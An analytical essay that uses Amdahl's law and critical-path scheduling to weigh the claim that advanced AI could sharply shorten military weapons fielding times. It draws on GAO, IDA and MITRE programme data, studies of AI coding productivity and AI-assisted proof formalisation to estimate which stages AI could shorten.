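# Amdahl's Law and the Bottleneck Argument About AI and Military Fielding Times

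## The dispute over how fast AI could put new weapons into service

According to the bottleneck argument, the slowest steps in turning a military idea into a weapon in service limit how much advanced AI can shorten the process. AI can help engineers design a missile and simulate its flights, but people still have to build it, test-fire it, set up a factory to make more and persuade a legislature to pay. If those steps take as long as they do now, they set a minimum for the total time. The argument applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering for how much faster a fixed job gets when only part of it speeds up.

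The bottleneck argument is a response to writers who expect AI to cut weapons development from decades to a few years. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States. The most expensive programmes there now take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a yearly review by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress.

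### The acceleration claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the claim its best-known form in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at intellectual work, running as billions of automated scientists and engineers. He argues that it could produce a century's worth of military advances in less than a decade. At that pace, armies would go from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then to stealth. To show the value of such a lead, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition some 20 to 30 years ahead in technology destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He concedes that nobody knows "the many frictions that could slow things down", but maintains that a decisive advantage would not require anything godlike.

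In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the same claim about technology in general, but they expect the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. Much weapons work looks more like drug development than mathematics, because a missile has to withstand real heat, vibration, and an enemy's attempts to defeat it.

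In OpenAI's *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) give a more concrete version. They suppose that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years at that rate would yield a hundred years of progress at the old one, so in 2040 the science of finding submarines would be where planners had expected it around 2130. The US Navy is buying twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and survive by staying hidden. Before the last one first deploys, the science would already be fifty years past the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and decline to predict dates.

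*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, cites a class of submarines that is meant to serve until late in the century. Construction of the first boat started in 2020 and is planned to finish in 2031. The paper describes weapons development and science as two clocks that defence planners have been able to treat as synchronised, and argues that AI will break the link between them.

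The comparison is somewhat biased against the submarine, however, because it sets how fast the attacker can do research against how fast the defender can build. An enemy who wants to find a Columbia needs working sensors in the water, and the most striking possibility that Pruet and colleagues discuss, superconducting detectors spread over many platforms, would take a lot of manufacturing. They also mention AI that picks a faint magnetic signal out of noise, which could arrive much sooner where suitable sensors are already at sea.

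### The bottleneck claim

In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, assumes very capable AI and argues that nearly everything physical would then be in short supply. Skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every step of weapons development. Once AI makes it abundant, the scarce inputs become laboratories, manufacturing lines, test ranges and the networks that collect data from combat. A laboratory would still have to make and measure any new material an AI proposed, and a plant would have to retool, find raw materials and hire skilled workers before anyone could fly an AI-designed aircraft.

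Lavelle adds that designers need reports from the front. The P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War, had disappointing range and altitude performance until pilots reported the faults and engineers fitted the Merlin engine. Without such reports, an AI would be solving the wrong problems.

Lavelle nevertheless says in the same article that the tempo of military innovation could shift "from decades to mere weeks", and urges the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025) to invest now in flexible factories and more test capacity. This advice assumes that money can widen the bottlenecks. Aschenbrenner's answer to the production bottleneck is that once AI solves robotics, robot factories will multiply and produce interceptors by the million. The two disagree mainly about whether production and testing will keep up without a deliberate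 effort beforehand, and less about whether weapons development will accelerate.

In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, a ChinaTalk interview, the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz raises a different obstacle, government adoption. He thinks the history of military innovation shows that a technical breakthrough does not guarantee adoption, though forecasts of sudden military transformation assume it does. The worry is that American companies will lead in AI while the American government lags, held back by old bureaucracy, its budgeting system and relations between the executive and Congress. China might reach the same technology later but adopt it faster. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared the situation to a feast set before someone whose "jaw is wired shut".

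Lavelle and Horowitz describe obstacles that need different remedies. Building a new test range, for example, would not fix a late budget. An estimate of how much AI can shorten the total fielding time has to count both kinds of delay separately.

The dispute matters even if each side is partly right. Tom Davidson's forum post *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage* combines technology that advances 30 times faster with procurement that still takes three years. The military would then field equipment about 90 years out of date by today's pace of progress. A company or government faction that bypassed procurement might outmatch it for $10 billion, compared with the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on its military each year. The argument's weak point is that bypassing procurement removes only the paperwork. A rogue builder would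 still need prototypes, somewhere to test them without attracting notice, and a factory.

### What fielding means

Fielding a weapon means putting it in the hands of ordinary military units that can use and maintain it. A prototype that engineers fly at a test range does not count, nor do stored missiles that no crew knows how to fire. Fielding time is the calendar time from the decision to seek a capability to its first use by ordinary units.

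Suppose an army wants a missile to shoot down cheap drones. Staff officers write down what the missile must do, compare the missile with other ways of doing the job, and seek approval and funding. Engineers design it. A company builds a few prototypes, and the company and the army test, repair and retest them. A factory then installs tooling, signs up suppliers and delivers a first batch, and soldiers train on it. Each of these parts is a stage, with its own start and end.

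The official American version has more gates. DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, divides the work into phases with a formal decision, called a milestone, between them:

| Phase | Main work | Decision that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of solutions | Requirements, comparison of alternatives | Milestone A |
| Maturing the technology | Prototypes, preliminary design | Milestone B |
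| Engineering development | Complete design, developmental testing | Milestone C |
| Production and deployment | Small first batches, operational testing, then full-rate production | None; support in service follows |

In operational testing, typical military users try out a weapon under realistic combat conditions, whereas in developmental testing, engineers check whether the design works. The decision to produce at full rate comes only after operational testing.

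Software on its own skips several of these stages, because copying a program onto another thousand computers doesn't require tooling a factory. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives the example of Maven, a targeting system the Pentagon has been developing since 2017. By an official's account, computer vision raised the number of targets it could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude model raised it to 5,000. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, finds software-only tools simpler to build and scale, though they too run into technical limits and institutional inertia.

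The bottleneck estimate applies to systems with a physical part, such as missiles, aircraft, ships and drones. It mostly does not apply to better software for weapons already in service, which can bring large gains. One example is AI guidance for Ukrainian drones, which were already in mass production. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, says in the ChinaTalk interview that average Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the time, and that AI guidance over the last stretch of the flight raises the rate above 80 per cent.

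### Inventing a weapon, fielding the first, fielding enough

People who argue about how fast AI could put new weapons into service often have different endpoints in mind. A technology has been invented once someone has shown that it works. Fielding the first unit takes longer, and fielding enough units to change the course of a war can take much longer still.

The Pentagon has terms for the later points. DAU defines initial operational capability as the point when some of the units due to receive a system have it and can use and maintain it, and full operational capability as the point when all of them do. Fielding time, as defined above, ends roughly at initial operational capability. "Enough to matter" has no official definition and depends on the enemy. Ukraine deploys about 9,000 drones a day, by Steckler's figures, and at that rate would use up a first batch of a few hundred within an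 hour.

Two recent American programmes show how far apart these points can be. In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator, which was meant to deliver multiple thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small attack drones that had already been used in Ukraine, so neither invention nor first fielding can explain the shortfall for the bulk of the order. Steckler, who interviewed two officials from the programme, attributes it largely to contracting rules and divided responsibility, and partly to a depleted industrial base.

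LUCAS, a cheap attack drone, went better. Its maker, a firm with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. That is remarkably quick, but it doesn't include the time between the decision to seek the weapon and the contract. The design also copies the Iranian Shahed, so much of the inventing was already done. LUCAS is good evidence that a simple weapon can reach its first users fast, but weaker evidence about complicated weapons or large numbers.

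Numbers would also matter in a war fought with advanced AI. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that well-armed opponents have so much firepower that no system survives long on the battlefield. An army equipped with the best AI would constantly need to replace its systems, and the rate of resupply would limit what it could do.

Some of the conflict between the claims goes away once scientific advances are separated from weapons in service. The submarine example concerns the state of science, and it could be right even if no navy fielded a new sensor for fifteen years. Aschenbrenner claims more than that. His century of "advances" might mean only inventions, but he also refers to tank armies and armadas of fighters, which are weapons in quantity, and the bottleneck argument applies fully to those.

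### The argument in premises

Written out, the bottleneck argument runs as follows:

1. A weapon with a physical part reaches service through a fixed list of stages. *(Disputed)*
2. Each stage has to wait for the one before it, so the fielding time is the sum of their lengths. *(Disputed)*
3. AI can greatly shorten desk work, which is work done with information alone, such as design, simulation and paperwork.
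4. Nothing can shorten the other stages, chiefly physical testing, production and human approval. *(Disputed)*
5. Therefore the fielding time cannot fall below the combined length of those other stages, however good the AI becomes.

The bottleneck argument's conclusion follows from its premises by simple addition. It sets a minimum fielding time but doesn't establish how long that minimum is. If testing, production and approval took two years in total, the argument would be sound and Aschenbrenner would still be roughly right about the pace. Both sides accept that AI speeds up desk work, though by how much is uncertain.

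Stages follow one another partly out of habit. GAO describes the Pentagon's current practice as "slow, linear development" and has for years recommended repeated short cycles of design and testing instead. Even in the official sequence, factories make the first batches before operational testing. When stages overlap, the fielding time is no longer their sum but the length of the critical path, the longest chain of stages that must follow one another.

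The claim that nothing can shorten the slow stages is probably too strong, and Lavelle's own call for investment makes sense only if it is false. Some stages seem easier to shorten than others. Steckler expects that a total war against an equal opponent would bring faster reviews and broad political support, but that some technical and industrial problems would be hard to solve even with abundant resources. If so, approval would be easier to speed up than production.

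Governments can remove some of the stages a weapon goes through before fielding. The Pentagon has already abolished its notoriously slow formal process for setting weapons requirements. Steckler points out that industry also used that process to learn what to build, and that uncertainty may grow without it. The Pentagon also has a rapid route meant to complete prototyping or fielding within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, and that programmes were leaving it without a weapon ready to field.

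## Listing the stages and finding which ones set the total

To estimate how much AI could shorten a weapons programme, an analyst first has to list the stages, how long each takes, and which must finish before others can start. Planners draw this as a network, with an arrow from each stage to those that wait for it. The critical path is the chain of stages that takes the longest. Stages off it have some float, or slack. GAO's scheduling guide, *Ten Best Practices*, describes float as the time an activity can slip before the delay affects the rest of the programme.

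### A small network

Suppose a company develops a surveillance drone in four stages:

| Stage | Months | Waits for | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 | Nothing | Month 6 |
| Building airframes | 12 | Design | Month 18 |
| Writing control software | 8 | Design | Month 14 |
| Flight tests | 10 | Airframes and software | Month 28 |

The flight tests need both the airframes and the software, so they cannot start until month 18. The critical path runs through design, airframes and flight tests, and takes 28 months. The software could finish up to four months late without delaying the flight tests.

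If AI cuts the software work from eight months to one, the programmers finish in month 7 and then wait eleven months for the airframes, so the total is still 28 months. Halving the design stage would save three months, because every other stage waits for it. Halving the airframe stage would save four months rather than six, because the airframes would then be ready before the software, putting the software on the critical path. Cutting the software work to one month as well would then help, bringing the total down to 22 months. The analyst therefore has to find the longest path again after every change.

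Faster programming would shorten a weapons programme only if software is on its critical path. *Acquisition Cycle Time* (Tate, 2016), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, says that the path has historically run mostly through hardware. Tate thought this might be changing, since almost every function of the F-35 fighter now depends on software. Some large programmes also consist mainly of software. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes one of them, OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites that the Space Force terminated in April 2026 after more than 13 years of development and $7 billion. Faster programming might have saved years on OCX.

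### How long programmes take

GAO's average of over 12 years comes from its 2026 assessment of 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes. It covers only the 75 major programmes, leaving out 23 on the rapid route and six that have not formally started. Of the 75, 43 had reached initial operational capability, after 132 months on average, and another 17 were expected to take 149 months. The other 15 had no date or a classified one. The average for the 60 programmes with dates is about 137 months, or 11.4 years, so "over 12 years" seems to fit the unfinished programmes better than the whole group.

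GAO expects the average to rise. The average leaves out six programmes that are still working out new dates, most of them after long delays. GAO also found eight programmes that had postponed tests or production decisions in the past year without changing the date of first use that depends on them. The Columbia-class submarine's official date, for example, has slipped by six months, although the programme estimates that the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery.

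The average can rise without the typical programme getting slower. Tate found a median of about eight years, with no upward trend since the late 1980s. Only the programmes with the largest procurement budgets, which also attract the most attention, showed an upward trend. Tate and GAO start counting at about the same point for most programmes, so the start date does not explain the gap between Tate's median of about eight years and GAO's average of twelve. A few very long programmes pull up an average but barely affect a median, which probably explains part of the gap. Tate and GAO also cover different sets of programmes.

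Average delivery times make the record look better than it is because they leave out cancelled programmes. Tate gives the example of the Marine Corps, which began trying to buy a fast amphibious troop carrier in 1995 and by 2016 expected to field one in 2025 at the earliest. An average of completed programmes would leave out most of those 30 years.

### The five-year route

Eighteen of 40 programmes entered the Pentagon's rapid route, officially the middle tier of acquisition, with immature technology. Engineers rate maturity on a nine-level scale, and GAO generally counts a technology as mature at level 7, when a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Some programmes entered with technology at level 3 or 4. GAO looked at eight programmes that entered with immature technology and are still on the route, and seven of them need to develop it further before fielding it.

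The F-15EX fighter entered the rapid route with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years, helped by being a new version of an aircraft that had been in service for decades. The B-52 bomber's engine replacement programme also started on the rapid route, but is now expected to deliver an initial capability 14 years after it began. The five-year limit applies to only one part of a programme, and fielding can take much longer.

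Physical testing can use up all the float in such a schedule. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* reports that the Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile had "effectively zero margin" left even after the service cut the planned test flights from seven to five. Programme officials told GAO that a serious failure in flight would probably push the remaining tests past the five-year deadline. Designing the next missile faster would not prevent that delay.

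GAO recommends that programmes on the rapid route start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agrees. This would probably make the official timelines shorter and more reliable. But somebody still has to mature the technology, and if they do it before the official start, the measured time falls by more than the real fielding time.

### How GAO gathers its data

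GAO takes most of its dates and costs from regular reports that programme offices submit to the Pentagon. It also sent a questionnaire to 72 programmes after testing the new questions. It compared the answers with budget documents, schedules and other records, and interviewed officials where something was unclear.

The averages in GAO's assessment cover only large, unclassified programmes. A major programme generally expects to spend more than $1 billion on development or $4.5 billion on procurement, in 2024 dollars. Cheap drones such as LUCAS fall far below those thresholds.

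GAO's figures also leave out some of the early work on most major programmes, so they are shorter than the full fielding time. GAO starts counting at about Milestone B, the decision to begin full engineering development. By then, staff may have spent years comparing alternatives, seeking money and maturing technology.

The bottleneck argument depends most on how people spend the time between milestones, and nobody can work that out from milestone dates alone. A five-year gap might include two years of design, or four, or a year when most of the staff waited for parts.

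### Dividing the time by stage

Manring and Fugate, two analysts at the non-profit research organisation MITRE, broke down the schedules of 80 major programmes. Manring and Fugate (2016), in *Schedule Analytics*, a study for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, found these averages:

| Period | Average months | Programmes with data | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone A to B: maturing the technology | 43 | 15 | 10–81 |
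| Milestone B to C: engineering development | 68 | 41 | 11–234 |
| Milestone C to initial operational capability | 42 | 30 | 2–146 |

The averages add up to 153 months, or 12.75 years, but each one comes from a different set of programmes, and the ranges are very wide. The phases also mix kinds of work that AI would affect very differently. Engineering development, which takes up 44 per cent of the total, includes detailed design as well as building prototypes, testing them and fixing what fails. The last phase includes early production, operational testing and training.

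*Schedule Estimating Relationship (SER) Development Using Missile and Radar Datasets* (Jardine, Moseley and colleagues, 2019), a Naval Center for Cost Analysis study, comes closer to separating design from the rest of the schedule. It uses dates from 58 missile and 53 radar programmes. For radars, the critical design review, where engineers show that the detailed design is ready to build, came 20 months after Milestone B on average, and initial operational capability came at 80 months. About three-quarters of the time from Milestone B to initial operational capability would therefore come after the review.

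A quarter is only a rough estimate of the share of time spent on desk work. The 20-month average comes from 27 radars and the 80-month average from 16. Engineers often build some hardware before the review and keep changing the design after it. The figures also leave out the time before Milestone B, which averaged 24 months for the 12 radars with data.

Missiles reached initial operational capability an average of 91 months after Milestone B. Jardine and colleagues tried hundreds of statistical models to see whether characteristics such as weight, range or speed could predict how long a phase would take. The best missile model explained about 8 per cent of the variation. Analysts estimating a new missile's schedule therefore have to rely mostly on comparisons with similar programmes, which may differ a lot from one another.

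### Dividing the delays by cause

Another approach is to ask why programmes finish late. *Reasons Behind Program Delays 2014 Update* (2014), from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, sorts the causes into five groups: problems conducting tests, faults found in developmental testing, faults found in operational testing, problems with funding or management, and problems with manufacturing, software or integration.

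Of the 115 delayed programmes that DOT&E studied, 87 were delayed at least partly by performance problems found during testing, according to *Assessing Weapon System Acquisition Cycle Times* (Van Atta, Kneece and colleagues, 2015), another IDA study. Problems with conducting the tests, such as a lack of test resources or instruments, contributed to only 26 of the delays, and DOT&E found no programme where they were the sole cause.

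At the present pace of design, most of the test-related delay seems to come from weapons that don't work well enough, and the extra test capacity Lavelle proposes would not fix them. AI might prevent some of these faults by improving designs, which could shorten the testing stage without making any single test faster. But if AI produced many more designs, test ranges could become scarce in a way they were not in these 115 programmes.

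Paperwork seems to cause less delay than critics of the Pentagon often suggest. Van Atta and colleagues examined six programmes in detail and found that bid protests, rewritten contracts and similar process delays usually added months, not years. The think tank CSIS concluded in 2020 that oversight by the Pentagon's central office takes time but does not appreciably slow major programmes. Neither finding shows how long the whole approval stage takes, because a slow approval does not count as a delay if the schedule allowed for it.

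All the figures on causes have the same problem. They count programmes that fell behind their plans, but don't break down the time the plans already allowed. Even the delays are hard to divide by cause. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays 2017 Update* (2018) lists a ten-year delay in transferring THAAD, a missile defence system, to the Army, and marks all five groups of causes, but doesn't show how many of the ten years were due to each.

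None of these studies cleanly divides fielding time into desk work, physical work and waiting, which is a serious gap because the bottleneck argument depends on those shares. The radar figures suggest that design takes a substantial minority of the time after Milestone B, but they are too limited to support a precise estimate for weapons in general.

### Common errors

Cost figures are easier to find than time figures, but they are not a substitute. RAND's figure of 21 per cent for testing fixed-wing aircraft, for example, is a share of development cost, which can differ from testing's share of development time. Suppose 500 engineers design a weapon in two months and 50 people then test it for ten months. If everyone earns the same, testing makes up a third of the labour cost but five-sixths of the time.

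Another error is to count waiting as work. Jardine and colleagues found that the contract for a new phase came two months after the official decision in missile programs and three months after it in radar programs, even when they left out extreme cases such as long protests. A radar can also be finished early and then wait for the aircraft or ship that will carry it. Breaking Defense mentions a missile-warning satellite that was complete in January 2026 but could not launch before October because the launch schedule was full. An analyst who counted those nine months as production might think a faster factory could save them, when the satellite needed an earlier launch slot.

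The choice of start date can also change the total. Manring and Fugate's average of 153 months runs from Milestone A. From Milestone B, their figures add up to 110 months, or a little over nine years, which is much closer to Tate's median. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle joined the rapid route in 2018, but its five-year clock started only in 2021, when the programme first committed funds. The radar for the F-16 fighter has a short official schedule partly because a prototype existed before the military stated a requirement.

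Measuring only part of the fielding time can distort how important desk work looks. Starting at the first prototype can make it look unimportant, which helps the bottleneck argument, while stopping when the first prototype flies can make it look dominant, which helps critics. Measuring the whole fielding time avoids both problems, but the data are poor. Van Atta and colleagues found no official definition of how long an acquisition takes, and no accessible database that systematically recorded the early decision they considered the best starting point.

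### An example programme

Since the real shares are uncertain, it helps to have a simple case for working through the arithmetic. Consider a fictional programme for a new missile, with six stages that follow one another:

| Stage | Months | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and funding | 24 | 16.7% |
| Design | 36 | 25.0% |
| Prototype building | 18 | 12.5% |
| Testing and fixes | 30 | 20.8% |
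| Production set-up and first deliveries | 30 | 20.8% |
| Unit training | 6 | 4.2% |
| Total | 144 | 100% |

The durations are invented for illustration. The total of 12 years is similar to the averages for large American programmes, but the split between stages is not an estimate from the data. If the clock started after approval and funding, the total would fall from 144 months to 120 and design's share would rise from 25 to 30 per cent, with no change in the work.

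Every stage in this programme is on the critical path, so a month saved in any of them takes a month off the total. In a real programme, some stages would overlap and some would have slack. For instance, the army might start training instructors while the factory was still making the first missiles, and a faster training course would then save less time than it appears to in the table.

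## Estimating how much AI speeds up design and other desk work

Design takes 36 of the 144 months in the example programme. To estimate how many of those months AI could save, an analyst needs the speed-up for the whole stage, which is the old duration divided by the new one. Most published figures measure something narrower, such as how fast people finish one task or how much code they write in a week.

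### What a speed-up has to measure

The ideal experiment would have two similar teams design the same missile, with one chosen at random to use AI. It would measure how long each team took to produce a design that was ready to build, including time spent checking the AI's work, correcting its mistakes and waiting for decisions. Governments are unlikely to pay for the same missile twice just for an experiment, so the evidence comes from smaller experiments and from records of what people produce at work.

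A task can speed up far more than the stage it belongs to. Suppose engineers spend four-fifths of the design stage drafting drawings, calculations and code, and the other fifth reviewing them. AI then speeds up the drafting but not the review:

| | Before AI | Drafting ten times faster | Instant drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting (months) | 28.8 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Review (months) | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
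| Whole stage (months) | 36 | 10.1 | 7.2 |
| Speed-up of the stage | 1 | 3.6 | 5 |

If review time doesn't change, the design stage can never be more than five times faster. The speedup could easily be smaller. If faster drafting gave reviewers twice as much to read, and review took twice as long, the stage would take 17.3 months, still about half the original time. AI might also help the reviewers, which would raise the limit.

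### Experiments with programmers

Programming is the best-measured kind of desk work, partly because programmers leave detailed records. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises two early results: a gain of 55.8 per cent for programmers building a small web server, which was a single, self-contained exercise, and 26 per cent more completed tasks for 4,867 developers in three field experiments. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gain in the field experiments went mostly to junior developers, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

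In a well-known trial from early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found that 16 experienced developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI. That result is now out of date. METR (2026) ran a larger trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, again randomly assigning whether AI was allowed on each task. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

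Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed some of the tasks with the largest speed-ups.

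At the other extreme, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of its own staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. Across the seven people involved, estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit because the model tended to overestimate this time and because people used Claude for extras they would otherwise have skipped. Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex and found that on a small but growing share of working days, one person produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided.

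METR also gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, at four times the old speed, and four hours in meetings. This eight-hour day covers work that used to take 20 hours, a speedup of 2.5 times, but 16 of those 20 hours were coding. If the original job had been half coding and half meetings, eight hours of work would now take five, a speedup of 1.6 times. For a weapons programme, the analyst has to use the shares of time from before AI, because the amount of work is fixed.

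Larger samples of ordinary work show moderate gains. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's introduction of two coding agents in early 2026 by counting merged pull requests, which are accepted changes to a program. Engineers who adopted the agents merged 24 per cent more than the researchers would have expected without them, with an interval from 14.5 to 33.7 per cent. If the changes were similar in size, the same amount of work would take about 19 per cent less time.

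The engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not correct for. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents. On the other hand, Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24 per cent comes on top of any gain from those.

### From more code to finished software

Programmers can produce much more code without finishing many more products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. For developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, they estimated these increases:

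| What they counted | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below one means that even unlimited code would yield only a limited number of releases.

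There are other possible explanations. Developers might put more into each release, and the study could measure software quality only indirectly. The study also looked at four large app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose but their total use did not. Some of the extra software may therefore be of little value, or users may need time to find it.

Another problem with using release counts to estimate fielding time is that they measure how much developers finish, not how long each project takes. A developer who runs two projects at once instead of one can double their output without finishing either project sooner, in which case an army waiting for one missile would not get it any earlier.

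### Whole projects done in days

Two mathematical projects from 2026 come closer to measuring how long a whole job takes. Both formalised proofs, which means rewriting them in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a job that mathematicians had expected to take years. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, while a researcher gave occasional high-level instructions.

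The second project formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines. They also had to resolve 34 notable problems in the published record. People did a good deal of this work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, and the agents started from a blueprint.

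These are very large speed-ups for entire projects, and an analyst who looked only at Microsoft's pull requests would not have seen that they were possible. But mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents had a rough outline of a proof to work from. Their task was more like turning a finished design into production drawings than inventing a weapon. The 11 days also exclude the work of developing Prove2Me, the platform on which the agents succeeded.

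Anthropic's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me helped by keeping a map of which theorems depended on which others, much like a planner's network of stages, so agents could work on separate parts at once.

A Chinese team formalised four of the theorems behind the classification in about seven months, according to a Chinese-language news report, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). Fifteen people had earlier needed six years for one of the four. But running independent tasks in parallel made the AI workflow only 4.2 times faster than running them one after another, because some steps had to wait for others. One of the proofs contained a chain of 458 levels, each depending on the one before. Desk work therefore also has a critical path, which adding more agents does not shorten.

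The agents could work so fast because Lean checked whether each step was valid. An agent could try an argument, fail and try again without waiting for a mathematician. In the drafting example, such a check would replace most of the 7.2 months of human review. People would still have to confirm that the computer was checking the right thing. Anthropic's team, for instance, confirmed that its statement of Fermat's theorem matched the one in Lean's standard library.

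### Which parts of weapons design a computer can check

Pruet and colleagues argue that AI can learn to solve any problem where success is measurable, given enough computing power and data. They add that progress so far has favoured problems with clear right and wrong answers. Weapons design contains some problems like that, but many others where a computer can check only part of the answer:

| Design task | What a computer can check | What remains uncertain |
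|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Connections, spacing and electrical load | Whether crews can reach and repair it |
| Flight software | Coding errors, and behaviour in simulated flights | Whether the simulation resembles real flight |
| Airframe shape | Approximate lift, drag and heating | Behaviour in conditions with few measurements |
| Homing sensor | Performance against simulated targets | What decoys and jamming the enemy will use |

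Tests can miss important errors in AI's work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a physicist who supervised an AI agent writing scientific software. The code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist found that one calculation made no physical sense. A weapons engineer would need the same kind of expertise to catch such errors, and reviewing AI's work this closely could take much of the time that faster drafting saves.

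The real test of a protein design is in the laboratory. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its models could design proteins using reasoning and code. *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the figures. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five targets, and specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked candidates for testing. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (about 11 per cent) bound their targets. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reached 19 per cent in its original paper.

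If each design independently had an 11 per cent chance of binding, a laboratory would need to test about 26 designs for a 95 per cent chance of finding one that binds. Laboratories routinely test that many proteins, but building and firing 26 rival missiles is not routine. The Air Force's hypersonic cruise missile has only five planned test flights. Missile designers therefore need to be much more confident in a design before they build it, which takes more analysis and review.

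The models did better when they changed proteins that already worked. When they redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 of the 182 new sequences (70 per cent) bound. Similarly, AI could probably speed up the design of a new version of a proven missile more than the design of a new kind of missile, because engineers would have more test data to check the design against.

### Reports from weapons engineering

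Chinese researchers have reported much larger speed-ups in military design. In the most striking case, according to Asia Times, an AI designed a warship's electrical systems in one day instead of 300. Asia Times got the story from the *South China Morning Post*, which relied on an article in the journal *Computer Integrated Manufacturing Systems* by a team from the China Ship Design and Research Center.

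The 300-fold speed-up applies to a ship's electrical design, and it would shorten the design stage only if that work were on the critical path. Electrical design is also a favourable case for AI, because a computer can check many of its rules. The figure is plausible for this task, but applying it to the whole design stage, let alone the whole ship, would be a mistake.

Another report, by Chen in the *South China Morning Post*, described an AI that could supposedly design hypersonic weapons by itself. The AI reportedly identified most of the shock waves in wind-tunnel tests without being told what to look for. This speeds up the analysis of test data and may help engineers choose the next design, but people still have to build a physical model and run the wind tunnel to get the data.

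A May 2026 story in the same newspaper said that AI was massively speeding up Chinese weapons development. But according to a summary of the story by Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's international affairs site, China's defence networks are cut off from the public internet, so researchers mostly cannot use current language models for sensitive weapons work. The summary also says that many of the experiments are exploratory and use non-sensitive research, and that China would have to build separate classified computing systems for AI to go further. The story is therefore weak evidence that any Chinese weapon has reached service sooner.

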